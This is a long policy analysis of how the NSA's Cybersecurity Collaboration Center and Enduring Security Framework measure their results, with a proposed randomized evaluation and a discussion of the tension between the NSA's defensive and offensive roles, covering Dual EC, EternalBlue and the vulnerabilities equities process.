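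If every service user counts as a partner, subtracting service users from the partner total leaves about 70 other partners in 2021, 150 in both 2022 and 2023, and 300 in 2024. These are presumably the large contractors, security vendors and cloud providers that trade findings with NSA analysts, though some smaller firms do this too. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, the page where contractors enroll, mentions "hundreds" of customers for the agency's threat intelligence service. The number of companies that trade findings with the center is therefore probably more than 300 but well below 1,300.

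The labels have also changed from year to year. The NSA (2023) described its 750 relationships as "across industry and government", so some of them may have been with agencies. A year later it called all 1,300 "industry partnerships" in the text and "DIB industry partners" in a graphic. The 2023 review also reported a 400% increase in service enrollments. Going from 150 companies to 600 is a 300% increase, so someone may have mistaken "four times as many" for "400% more".

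### How much contact does each partner have?

Dividing 35,000 exchanges by 1,300 partners gives about 27 per partner in fiscal 2024, or one every two weeks. The same calculation gives about 33 for 2022 and 40 for 2023. The average thus fell by roughly a third from 2023 to 2024, as one would expect if many of the new partners joined for the filtering service rather than to exchange information.

An average is misleading here. If 100 large companies each had one exchange with the center every working day, they would account for about 25,000 of the 35,000 exchanges, and the other 1,200 partners would average about eight a year. If only 300 companies took part at all, they would have averaged more than two exchanges a week each, which would be a close working relationship.

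The NSA hasn't published a definition of an exchange. Its 2022 review describes exchanges as "robust" and "bidirectional", so presumably the company has to reply, but a thank-you for one domain name and a week of joint work on an intrusion might each count as one exchange. The channel count is also ambiguous. SIGNAL Media reported 350 chat channels about three years after the center opened, and by March 2024 Adamski cited 800 "collaboration platforms". Either the center more than doubled its channels in a short time or she was counting more kinds of contact.

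The reviews also mention "billions of endpoints" (computers, phones and other devices) that the center's work is supposed to protect. In 2022 the NSA estimated its partners' "cumulative" reach at 2 billion. This figure seems to add up each technology company's customers, so a laptop with one partner's operating system and another's antivirus program could count twice. It also counts every device a warning could help, though most warnings won't lead to a change on most of them.

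### What share of defense contractors does the center reach?

The 1,000 companies using the free services are at most 1% of the defense industrial base, based on the NSA's 2024 count of more than 100,000 companies. A June 2022 NSA item gives a larger count, "hundreds of thousands" of companies around the world, which would make the share half a percent or less. MeriTalk's *NSA Cyber Official Discusses Cyber Partnerships* reports that Adamski has used a figure of over 300,000, which would make it about a third of a percent.

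Growth has also been slower than the NSA intended. In its 2022 review, the agency wrote that it would focus in 2023 on extending the services to "thousands" of companies, but by the end of fiscal 2024 it had reached 1,000. It added about 450 companies in one year and 400 in the next, and at 400 a year it would need almost 250 years to enroll 100,000.

The raw share understates the center's reach in one respect, because some contractors matter far more than others. In 2022 the large contractors among its partners accounted for 80% of the Defense Department's acquisition spending. The NSA also directs its recruiting at suppliers of priority weapons and companies supporting US forces in the Pacific, so its 1% is probably more valuable to a spy than a random 1% would be. But large contractors pass much of their money on to subcontractors, along with drawings and specifications, and a partnership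 with the contractor doesn't protect the subcontractors' networks.

### What do the blocked threats mean?

The DNS filter produces the biggest totals, and they are the hardest to interpret. The number of blocked lookups rose from about 400 million in the 2022 review to 10 billion in the next one. If both numbers were right, the filter would have blocked about 26 million lookups a day between the two reviews. It was handling close to 100 million lookups a day in 2022 and 70 million in May 2024, so it would have blocked between a quarter and more than a third of them, compared with about one in 600 in its first year.

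The 2023 review suggests a likelier explanation. In one place it describes the 10 billion as domains "processed and/or blocked", which could include harmless lookups that the filter let through. A flyer in the same review gives 1 billion blocks on one page and 10 billion on the next. If the lower number is right, the filter blocked about 2% of lookups, which is easier to believe.

The NSA's indicators accounted for 3.2 million of the 3.4 million blocks, or 94%, at the 20 or so companies that supply US forces in Europe. In the 2023 review, they had accounted for only 20 million of the 10 billion blocks, or 0.2%. Part of the gap arose because the NSA developed its custom list for the filter only in 2023, while the 10 billion included blocks since the launch. The suppliers may also have faced hackers whom the NSA was watching unusually closely.

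A few infected computers could have the same effect, because malware that can't reach its controller often keeps trying. A computer that looks up the same blocked domain once a minute produces more than 500,000 blocks in a year, so seven could account for all 3.4 million. The total is therefore consistent with either a large campaign against these companies or a handful of infections that nobody had cleaned up.

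The NSA would have to report how many different domains and computers were involved, and how many of the domains were already on the filter's commercial lists, to show a benefit. The company that runs the filter receives hundreds of new indicators from the NSA each week, and could probably check which ones it didn't already have and how many days passed before other security companies listed them. A lead of three weeks over the commercial lists would be good evidence that the NSA adds something. It would still be necessary to check whether the enrolled companies suffered fewer break-ins than similar firms with an ordinary filter.

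### Weaknesses found and weaknesses fixed

The figures from the automated penetration tests come closer to measuring a result, because a company can repair the weaknesses the tests find. The NSA first reported 25,000 weaknesses found in a small pilot. In August 2025, Bailey Bickley, who runs the center's work with contractors, gave newer figures at the Black Hat security conference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025), the tests had found 50,000 vulnerabilities at 200 contractors, which had dealt with more than 70% of them.

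That is an average of 250 per company, with up to 75 left. Whether this is good depends on which ones remain, since an intruder may need only one. Bickley also said the companies repaired flaws much faster than the industry standard, but the magazine gives no times for either.

Her best example was a research company with several defense contracts. Within five minutes, the test reached over three million files, including very sensitive information about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. The company was probably better off knowing this, though the article doesn't report what it did about the problem.

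The tests could also provide an outcome measure. Horizon3.ai, the company that makes the tool, reported that the tool typically took 13 minutes to gain full control of a network. If outside testers using a different tool came back a year later and needed days, or failed, the contractors' networks would be harder to break into. It would help to run the same test on companies still waiting to join, because defenses might have improved everywhere in the meantime. Horizon3.ai's chief executive expected the program to grow from 200 companies to 1,000 during 2025, so plenty of companies should have been waiting.

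### Warnings and the Citrix flaw

When hackers start to exploit a known flaw, the center warns the enrolled companies that appear to have it. According to the 2023 review, it sent more than 550 such notices, and 80% of them got a response. The NSA wrote that this proved companies were fixing problems before a break-in, but a reply may only mean that someone read the message, and about 110 notices got no reply. A second scan a week later would show how many of the companies had installed the patch.

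The Citrix case is the closest the reviews come to an outcome measure. The center's scans helped uncover a Chinese-linked campaign that used a flaw in Citrix's networking products to target contractors, and the NSA published a warning as Citrix released the patch. Within days, the number of vulnerable servers in the United States and allied countries fell by almost 25%, according to independent researchers cited by the NSA. This figure is better than the others because outsiders produced it and because it counts vulnerable servers instead of the agency's own activity.

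It still doesn't isolate the NSA's contribution. Many administrators would have installed a critical Citrix patch without hearing from an intelligence agency, and three quarters of the servers were still vulnerable when the researchers counted. If enrolled contractors had patched faster than other Citrix customers, that would be evidence that the CCC in particular helped, and the NSA has the scans it would need to check this.

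### How often did the ESF meet?

The ESF has far fewer published numbers. CISA's archived list, *Cross Sector Working Groups*, includes nine ESF meetings, with two in 2022, three in 2023 and four in 2024. The first was on April 4, 2022, and the last was on December 5, 2024, about three months before DHS ended CIPAC. For the same three years, the document lists 25 meetings of a group on industrial control systems and 31 of a task force on the technology supply chain.

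The comparison makes the ESF look less active than it probably was. It published eleven papers between the first and last of those meetings, and its members can't have written them in nine sessions. Most likely, the listed meetings were those of the whole group, and the panels drafted the papers elsewhere.

The ESF's membership figures don't agree either. Its booklet appears to put the group at 34 companies in 2023, but the NSA's review for that year credits 62 industry partners. The larger number may include trade associations and invited experts who worked on a single paper.

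### Measures the NSA has not published

The NSA probably knows more about the CCC's results than it has released. It wrote in the 2022 review that the center tracks performance indicators monthly and quarterly, but didn't list them. Adamski said the agency also gets feedback "directly from our adversaries" through signals intelligence. An intercepted message in which a hacker complains that his domains have stopped working, for instance, would be excellent evidence, but the agency could hardly publish it.

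Secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving out results from the pilot projects. In 2023 the center began four of them, on cloud security, threat hunting, phishing and automated penetration testing. Each was to run for twelve months and test whether the service was effective against foreign states, cheap, and easy to extend to more companies. Penetration testing became a regular service in 2024. The 2024 review reports how many weaknesses it found, but not whether it was effective against foreign states. The review's account of the center's services doesn't mention the other three pilots.

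## Has anyone independent tested whether these partnerships work?

The closest thing to an independent test came in 2011, nine years before the CCC opened, when Carnegie Mellon University studied a pilot in which the NSA supplied classified threat data to protect a group of defense contractors. The data seldom caught anything the companies would have missed. The NSA's inspector general has since audited many other parts of the agency's work, but four recent public summaries of those audits contain no measurement of what the ESF or the CCC achieves.

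### What the auditors have examined

The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) works inside the agency but also answers to Congress, and it summarizes its audits twice a year. Its summaries for April 2023 to March 2024 and for October 2024 to September 2025 list no audit or evaluation that names the ESF or the CCC.

Two of its projects came fairly close. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) for April to September 2023 describes a check of whether hackers had broken into the NSA's own systems through a software flaw behind a large attack on government and industry. The auditors found no break-in but had three findings about the agency's internal response. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for the six months to March 2025 describes an evaluation of what the NSA had done before and during an earlier attack on the government and companies. The auditors had no concerns about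 those actions but saw room for improvement in the agency's "policies, procedures, and methods regarding cybersecurity information." That could include how it shares information with companies, but the report doesn't elaborate or name the attack.

Much of the inspector general's other work concerns money, field sites and staff. For example, the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) for the winter of 2023–24 covers the agency's accounts and how it divides resources with Cyber Command.

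An audit of the CCC could still exist. MeriTalk reported in 2018 that the full audits stay on a classified website, and some of the public titles reveal very little. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for April to September 2025 lists one as "Evaluation of NSA Processes". The auditors recommended closer compliance with policies and better record-keeping, which could apply to almost any office at the NSA. Four half-yearly summaries from one inspector general also don't rule out an audit from another period, or a study by the GAO, the Defense Department's inspector general, the Congressional Research Service, a congressional committee or a university.

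The GAO's 2023 survey and Reiber's interviews relied on asking people, and neither compared companies that had the NSA's help with companies that didn't.

When security rules are compulsory, the GAO can compare what people did with what the rules required. In 2026, for example, it found deficiencies in how another Pentagon agency oversees contractors that hold classified information, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. Companies join the CCC voluntarily, so an auditor would have to find out whether its help made any difference, which is much harder.

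### The 2011 pilot

In the Pentagon's pilot, the NSA gave the contractors' internet providers "signatures", which are patterns that identify malicious code or suspicious behavior on a network. According to *FOIA Cases*, a page from the privacy group EPIC, the providers were AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink, and the contractors included Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The providers compared the contractors' traffic with the signatures, quarantined malicious emails and redirected traffic that was heading for known malicious sites. The NSA didn't have to monitor the contractors' networks itself.

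The CCC's DNS filter works in much the same way, with an intermediary company applying the NSA's secret knowledge to a contractor's traffic. The main differences are that the filter checks only domain names and most of its users are small firms.

Officials were optimistic at first. In August 2011, about halfway through a planned 90-day trial, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn told an industry forum that the pilot had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions and revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen", according to *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, Miles's report for the military's press service.

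The Defense Department commissioned the Carnegie Mellon study and sent it to Congress in January 2012, but did not publish it. The public figures come from a Washington Post story that other outlets summarized, so the outlets' agreement isn't independent confirmation. According to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012), the pilot detected 52 incidents of malicious activity, and only two of these detections (about 4%) came from the NSA's data. ExecutiveGov specifies that these two did not come from data the companies already had.

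Part of the problem was that in the early stages the signatures were "stale when deployed", according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. A signature loses much of its value once attackers change their code, or once security companies find the same code and update their products to detect it.

The researchers also found that internet providers could handle the NSA's data safely and that the government had avoided monitoring private networks directly. They thought the protection could especially help companies with less mature defenses.

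That last finding limits what we can infer about the CCC from the 4%. The pilot included the biggest American weapons makers, which could afford good security and probably had less to gain from the NSA than almost any other contractor. A machine shop with no security staff might miss many more of the 52 incidents on its own, but an ordinary commercial filter might catch most of them, in which case the NSA's contribution would still be small.

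The sample of 52 incidents is also small. Even if it were representative, the true share could be anywhere from about half a percent to 13%. The press accounts don't give the severity of the two incidents, and one stolen aircraft design could matter more than fifty routine infections.

Lynn's claim of hundreds of stopped intrusions doesn't necessarily contradict the study, because a single incident might involve the same malicious email arriving in a hundred inboxes. But if the companies' own data would have stopped most of those emails anyway, his figure exaggerated what the NSA added. The CCC's totals of blocked lookups have the same weakness.

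### How officials replied

Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, called the pilot largely successful in an interview for Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012). He acknowledged legal, technical and policy challenges, and said the study's lessons would help improve the program. He also said that most partnerships between government and industry added little to cybersecurity, but that this one had shown it could provide "some additional measure of protection". He considered it one more tool for managing risk, though not a perfect or bulletproof one.

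Two extra detections are some additional protection, so Rosenbach's defense is compatible with the study. But a program can meet his low standard and still be a poor use of money, particularly if the companies could have bought better protection for the same price.

Representative James Langevin, who co-founded the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus, supported sharing data with industry but thought signature-based defenses would never be enough on their own.

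### What the pilot became

The government expanded the program anyway. The Department of Homeland Security took over the relationship with the internet providers in January 2012, and its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2012) describes the next version as a joint "proof of concept".

Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012) cites a report in which a Pentagon spokesman confirmed that five of the original 17 companies had withdrawn by October. He said they had chosen to spend their resources on other priorities. Commentary in Nextgov's *Pentagon's cyber pilot dropout rate signals trouble ahead* (2012) suggested that taking part had been too burdensome. The withdrawals are weak evidence about the data's quality, since a company might leave a useful program that took too many resources. But a company would be less likely to leave if the program was catching spies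 that nobody else could detect.

In February 2013 the program, by then called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, received a mandate to serve all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. A DHS official said about 54 companies were interested but the program hadn't expanded beyond the original 17 or so, according to Federal News Network's *DHS finds classified cyber sharing program slow to take off*. The government offered no funding, so companies had to decide whether a secure facility and network upgrades were worth the expense.

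The DHS Office of Inspector General's 2014 audit, *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program*, counted 40 participants in May 2014. Two months earlier, only three of the 16 sectors had been receiving the service, through two providers. DHS was sending those providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One provider complained that some were redundant, and that most of the information was unclassified and available from other sources.

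The complaint resembles what Carnegie Mellon had found two years earlier, but the department couldn't check whether it was right. Its analysts had no way to verify that an indicator was accurate or unique to the program. The auditors concluded that without a better system for tracking the data, the department would not be able to "accurately gauge the effectiveness of each indicator and the program". They also credited it with having developed reporting and metrics, so officials could count indicators without knowing whether they helped. (The department's response satisfied the inspector general enough to close this recommendation when the audit came out.)

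The auditors set out to determine how effectively the program distributed information, so they examined enrollment, security checks and the quality of the indicators. They didn't examine how many intrusions the participants suffered, so they didn't measure protection either.

By 2021, any U.S.-based organization could sign up for the program through one of three providers, according to CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2021). CISA has since archived its page on the program, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, and it is unclear whether the service still operates.

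### Why good evidence is scarce

When protection succeeds, there is very little to count. Suppose the NSA warns the submarine valve maker about a domain, the company blocks it, and nothing happens for a year. The warning may have stopped a foreign spy, or the spy may never have meant to target the company. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know what happened to similar companies that got no warning.

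Companies that enroll are not a random selection, however. In 2022 only about 1% of defense firms used the Pentagon's free security services. David McKeown, then a senior Pentagon technology official, thought some stayed away because they feared a leak if officials found their networks "abysmal" (Government Executive, *Contractors' Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities*, 2022). If he is right, the worst-protected firms are missing from the enrolled group, which would make the services look better than they are. But companies may also sign up after hackers have attacked them, which would make the services look worse. It isn't possible to tell which effect is larger without more information.

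Secrecy makes the comparison even harder. A list showing which intrusions the NSA's data caught, and when, would help a foreign intelligence service work out which of its tools the agency knew about. The comparison also requires companies' records of what happened on their networks, which they have their own reasons to keep private. ESF members also needed written permission to tell the public what they had learned in meetings.

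Secrecy can't fully explain the lack of independent evaluations. The DHS inspector general published a critical audit of the DHS program even though it handled indicators classified as high as top secret. An evaluator could report whether enrolled companies had fewer intrusions, and by how much, without naming any company or domain.

*Cyber Defense Management* (2016), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers on the Defense Science Board, recommended collecting and analyzing data on attacks, and discussed how to relate spending on defense to resilience. Pentagon programs still mostly publish counts of their activity. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), for example, gives the number of threat reports (1,296) and indicators (170,503) in a year, but not the number of intrusions they prevented.

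Better data from individual companies would only partly solve the problem. Lawfare published an analysis arguing that most security metrics are designed for a single organization and are of little use for judging whether defenders in general are gaining on attackers. For example, a contractor may become safer because spies have switched to targeting another company.

### A test the NSA could run

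The CCC's free services would be fairly easy to test, because the NSA can't enroll every eligible contractor at once. Suppose 1,000 companies apply in a year when the NSA has room for 500. A lottery could decide who starts immediately and who waits twelve months. The waiting companies would keep their existing protection, and the NSA would still alert them if it saw an attack under way.

The lottery would make the two groups similar in everything except the services, including traits that are hard to measure, such as how careful the owner is. Researchers should then compare the companies by the group the lottery put them in, even if some of the first 500 never switch the filter on. Dropping those companies would remove some of the least organized firms from one group while leaving similar firms in the other.

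An outside body, such as the GAO or a university with cleared staff, should choose the measures before the trial starts and publish the results whatever they are. Patching speed would be the easiest to measure. When a manufacturer patches a serious firewall flaw, anyone scanning the internet can often see which companies still run the old version, so the researchers wouldn't need access to either group's networks. They could record how many companies in each group had installed the patch after two weeks, then warn the rest. If hackers started using the flaw sooner, the researchers would have to send the warning immediately.

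Intrusions are a more important measure, and some data on them already exists. Contractors must file a report when hackers affect their unclassified networks or the sensitive information on them, and all of these reports go to the Pentagon's cyber crime center. The center could match the reports to the two groups and give the researchers only the totals.

Those totals could be misleading, because a company with better monitoring finds more intruders. If the DNS filter exposed ten infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, the enrolled group would report more incidents and look less safe. To correct for this, a separate team could use the same tools to inspect a random sample of companies from each group at the end of the year. The people judging the results should not know which companies had been enrolled.

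The number of companies needed depends heavily on how common the outcome is. The rates in this table are invented for illustration. The last column gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Outcome | Waiting companies | Enrolled companies | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches a serious flaw within two weeks | 40% | 55% | about 170 that use the affected product |
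| Has a confirmed intrusion of any kind in a year | 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |
| Has a confirmed intrusion by a foreign state in a year | 0.5% | 0.25% | about 9,400 |

The CCC has been adding about 400 service users a year, so it could study patching soon, especially if researchers combined the results for several flaws. A trial of all intrusions would need more new users each year or several years to enroll them. The trial in the last row would need nearly 19,000 companies, many times the number enrolled by 2024, even assuming that the services cut state intrusions in half.

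The NSA's eligibility rules are broad enough that 19,000 companies could qualify in principle, but finding that many willing to take part would be harder. The most skilled state hackers can stay hidden for years, so a one-year trial would miss some of the break-ins. Measuring whether companies patch faster is a reasonable substitute for counting break-ins that use known flaws, but it doesn't show whether the services stop a spy who has found a new flaw.

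A third group of companies could get a commercial DNS filter without the NSA's indicators, which would show whether the agency's intelligence itself makes a difference. If they did as well as the companies with the full service, the government could buy everyone an ordinary filter and save its analysts' time. Carnegie Mellon asked essentially the same question in 2011, but this test would use small companies, which seem more likely to benefit.

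Even a well-run trial would cover only companies that apply, so it couldn't show what the services would do for the firms McKeown worried about. The NSA would probably refuse to make its most important suppliers wait for the services, so the trial would leave out the companies foreign states most want to attack. A tip from an enrolled company could also lead to a patch that protects the waiting group, which would make the services look less useful than they are.

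A lottery wouldn't work for the CCC's exchanges with large technology companies, because there are too few such companies and they differ too much. The inspector general could instead draw 400 exchanges at random from a year's total. For each one, auditors with the right clearances would ask whether the company already had the information, what it changed as a result and how quickly. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate the share of useful exchanges to within about five percentage points, and drawing it at random would prevent the agency from choosing only its best examples.

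The ESF has had so few projects that an evaluator could examine them all. For the BIOS project, the best evidence would be the manufacturers' engineering plans dated before and after the 2010 briefing. If Dell or HP had already scheduled signed updates for the same year, the briefing changed much less than its supporters believe.

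## Can companies trust an agency that also breaks into systems?

Suppose a company that makes firewalls finds a serious flaw in its product and asks the CCC whether foreign hackers already know about it. The company wants to fix the flaw, but the NSA also gathers signals intelligence, and a foreign ministry may use the same firewall. Until the ministry patches its firewall, the NSA could use the company's information to break into the ministry's network.

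The NSA's two missions conflicted less during the Cold War. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* explains that the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so breaking it didn't put American companies at risk. Today a Russian official and a Texas hospital may run the same version of Windows, so a flaw that lets the NSA spy on the official could also leave the hospital open to attack.

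There is no well-documented public case of the NSA exploiting a flaw that a partner had reported to it in confidence. But companies have given officials information that would make this possible. Bloomberg reported in June 2013 that Microsoft told US agencies about flaws in its software before it released fixes. Microsoft said this gave the government an early start on protecting itself. Officials told Bloomberg that such warnings could also help the government exploit software sold abroad, and that Microsoft didn't ask how agencies used them.

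### Who decides whether to keep a flaw

When a federal agency discovers a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about, officials can tell the manufacturer or keep it secret for use in spying and military operations. They make this choice through the vulnerabilities equities process, in which "equities" are the agencies' competing interests. Until 2010, the NSA's director made this decision alone, and didn't always want to keep flaws secret. Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that some were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them.

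The White House published the rules in November 2017. The voting agencies include the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Justice, Energy and Commerce, as well as the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but no company has a seat. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat, as it does for the ESF.

An agency that finds a flaw submits it to the secretariat, which informs the other agencies. They consider how many people rely on the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, whether the manufacturer could fix it, and what intelligence the United States would lose by disclosing it. If they can't agree, they vote, and an agency on the losing side can appeal. If they keep a flaw secret, they must reconsider that decision after one year, as The Washington Times (2017) reported when the rules came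 out.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that loopholes let the government withhold some flaws from the group's review. For example, an agency may have bought a hacking tool under a contract that forbids it to tell the targeted product's manufacturer how the tool works.

### What the reports reveal

Senator Ron Wyden made one year's results public as the Biden administration was ending. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws to manufacturers or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The intelligence agencies didn't know how many the manufacturers had patched, because they don't collect that information.

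The number of flaws the government kept is missing. According to the text on GovInfo, the law requires the number of flaws agencies submitted for review to be given to Congress in a classified report. Without that number, the public can't tell whether the 39 disclosed flaws were nearly all of those submitted or a small fraction.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Its director later testified that the figure for the whole government was around 93%, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nothing ties that percentage to fiscal 2023, when there were 29 new submissions, but at that rate the government would have withheld about two of them.

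A high percentage of flaws disclosed would be less reassuring than it sounds. A former White House official quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought it reasonable to assume that the NSA had used many of the flaws before disclosing them. The ten reconsidered flaws, a quarter of the total, are consistent with this, since the government had presumably kept them for a year or more. A percentage also counts every flaw equally, so a bug in an obscure program would count as much as a way into most of the world's Windows computers.

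### Google's private cables

Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the Washington Post reported in October 2013 that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were collecting data from the links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. Google encrypted connections between users and its servers, but when it copied email between data centers over private cables, much of the data traveled unencrypted. The agencies tapped these links outside the United States.

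One of the documents dated from January 2013, seven months after General Alexander invited Google's chairman to a secret briefing in June 2012 on making phones more secure. There is no evidence that Google's engineers revealed the cables' weakness at an ESF meeting, but the company had good reason to feel that it had been helping one part of the agency while another part tapped its network.

Google responded by encrypting the links. Landau notes that Google already encrypted email by default, and that Yahoo and Microsoft didn't follow until the October reports. The technology companies had begun to defend themselves against the NSA much as they would against any other skilled intruder.

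### Dual EC, a standard with a possible secret key

In 2006, NIST, the federal standards agency, published Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers. Encryption programs need random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted messages.

The method uses points on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a large number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The standard specified two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number, s. In each round it computes sQ and releases most of the result as its "random" output, then uses sP to get the next secret number.

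This is safe only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose the person who chose them started with Q, picked a number e, and set P = eQ. That person sees the output sQ and multiplies it by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The answer gives the generator's next secret number, which lets the eavesdropper predict all later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each result, so the eavesdropper has to try 65,536 possibilities, but a computer can do that very quickly.

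Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this danger in 2007. The NSA had supplied the points in the standard, and there was no way to check how it had chosen them. In 2013, after new reports based on Snowden's documents, NIST advised people to stop using the method, then withdrew it in 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept the number e, but Landau describes the algorithm as insecure against at least the agency's own intelligence side.

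The Intercept cites a Reuters report that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to use a weak random number generator in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. In 2014 The Intercept also published a 2004 NSA briefing paper that describes the agency working with particular American companies to make their encryption systems "exploitable". The paper doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them later joined the ESF.

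A secret weakness can also help others, including foreign spies. Juniper, which makes network equipment, used a version of Dual EC with its own value for the point Q. The design already had room for a trapdoor, so intruders who got into Juniper's code in 2012 only had to replace Q. Researchers later concluded that whoever had chosen the new point could read supposedly private traffic.

Dual EC damages the partnerships more than any other episode in the NSA's record because it relied on the agency's reputation for good security advice, which ordinary espionage, such as tapping a foreign cable, does not. NSA employees also contributed to NIST's guidelines on server firmware, but these are easier to trust because, unlike Dual EC, they contain no unexplained numbers, and engineers can test the protections themselves.

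### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that used a flaw in Windows file sharing to run code on another computer without the user clicking on anything. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. The next month, someone built it into WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded payment and spread by itself. WannaCry crippled computers in more than 150 countries and briefly disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to The Washington Times.

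Microsoft had released a patch in March, a month before the leak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. The warning probably prevented a much worse outbreak. But the agency had reportedly used the tool for more than five years. If it had disclosed the flaw at the start, hospitals would have had years to install the patch instead of two months.

Guariglia (2026), testifying to Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cited EternalBlue and another NSA tool, EpMe. The security firm Check Point found in 2021 that a Chinese hacking group had been using a copy of EpMe since 2014. Lockheed Martin, one of the contractors in the NSA's 2011 pilot, reported to Microsoft an attack that used the flaw EpMe exploited. When the NSA keeps a flaw secret, it can endanger the companies it is supposed to defend.

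### The record in the NSA's favor

An older case took almost twenty years to look good for the agency. In the 1970s, as Landau recounts, the NSA evaluated a cipher from IBM that became the government's Data Encryption Standard. The key shrank from 64 bits to 56 along the way, which made it 256 times faster to try every key. Many people suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break. In the early 1990s researchers showed that the design resisted a kind of attack that IBM and the NSA had known about in 1975 but the public had not. The agency seems to have accepted a shorter key while making sure that the cipher had no easier way in. (The short key did become a problem. In 1998 the EFF built a machine that could try all the keys in about nine days.)

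The best-known recent example is a Windows flaw that the NSA reported to Microsoft. In January 2020, the agency let Microsoft credit it for the report. Windows uses digital signatures to check who made a program or runs a website. In one common type of signature, the public key is an agreed starting point multiplied by the private key. Windows checked that the public key matched a trusted one, but it didn't properly check the starting point. An attacker could therefore use the trusted public key as the starting point and 1 as the private key. Multiplying them gave the trusted public key, so Windows accepted the forgery.

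This flaw could have let an attacker make malware look like a genuine update from a trusted company. It would have been very useful to a spy agency, but the NSA reported it. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, presented the agency's being publicly credited as a way to build trust. The agency reported more flaws in the following years, including the Exchange ones in 2021. In 2022 Microsoft patched a Windows printing flaw that the NSA had reported, and Microsoft later found that Russian military hackers had been using it since at least 2020.

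Microsoft named the NSA as the source of these disclosures, so companies don't have to rely on the agency's own account. The disclosures show that the NSA sometimes reports valuable flaws it could have kept secret, but not how often, because it can publicize the flaws it reports and stay silent about those it keeps.

### Should the defenders leave the NSA?

The President's Review Group, which President Obama set up after the Snowden leaks, recommended making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency, according to the White House's (2013) summary of the group's report. The new agency would have stayed in the Defense Department and reported to the Secretary of Defense's cyber policy staff. The group wanted the split because the directorate did no foreign intelligence work. It also wanted to separate Cyber Command from the NSA.

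The government did neither. Instead, the NSA merged its defenders with its spies in 2016. In *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016), emptywheel criticized the merger and objected that it would shape the country's approach to cybersecurity mostly in secret, with little scrutiny beyond the intelligence committees. The cybersecurity center planned for 2027 will have its own staff, but it will share a director with the centers that spy.

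Landau's history supports keeping the NSA's defenders inside the agency. She thinks the NSA was the right agency to help Google after the 2009 break-in, and she calls Google's much-criticized decision to ask for its help "the sensible approach". As evidence, she cites the agency's shift, from the mid-1990s, from delaying the spread of encryption to helping companies secure their networks, even though its targets could use the same protection. By then the military depended so heavily on private networks that defending them had become a matter of national security.

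Her account shows that the defenders can win an argument inside the NSA. But she also describes the agency promoting an insecure algorithm in the 2000s while giving good help elsewhere, so a company couldn't have assumed the defenders had won in its case.

Separation would make it easier for a company to ask for help, since the officials it talked to would have no spying mission. But those officials would also be further from the intelligence that makes their advice valuable. Separation also wouldn't decide what happens to flaws, because the NSA would keep finding them and the agencies would still have to vote on them. The review group separately recommended that the government use unknown flaws only briefly and in rare cases, and that it stop undermining encryption standards. These recommendations should matter more than separation to a company worried about another Dual EC.

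### The British arrangement

Britain kept its cyber defenders inside its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, but gave them a public identity. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, has its own name, chief executive and London offices, and it advises the public as well as government and industry. A small business can use its advice without knowing much about GCHQ. The United States divides this work between the CCC and CISA.

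The British defenders also have more say over whether flaws are disclosed. Under the equities process that GCHQ described in 2018, the NCSC's chief executive is in charge of the committee that oversees the decisions. An independent commissioner, a senior judge, reviews the process. In the American version, the secretariat belongs to the NSA as a whole. The NCSC has also disclosed flaws itself. Microsoft credited it in 2019 with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malware spread much as EternalBlue did, and in 2022 with helping the NSA report another flaw in how Windows checks signatures.

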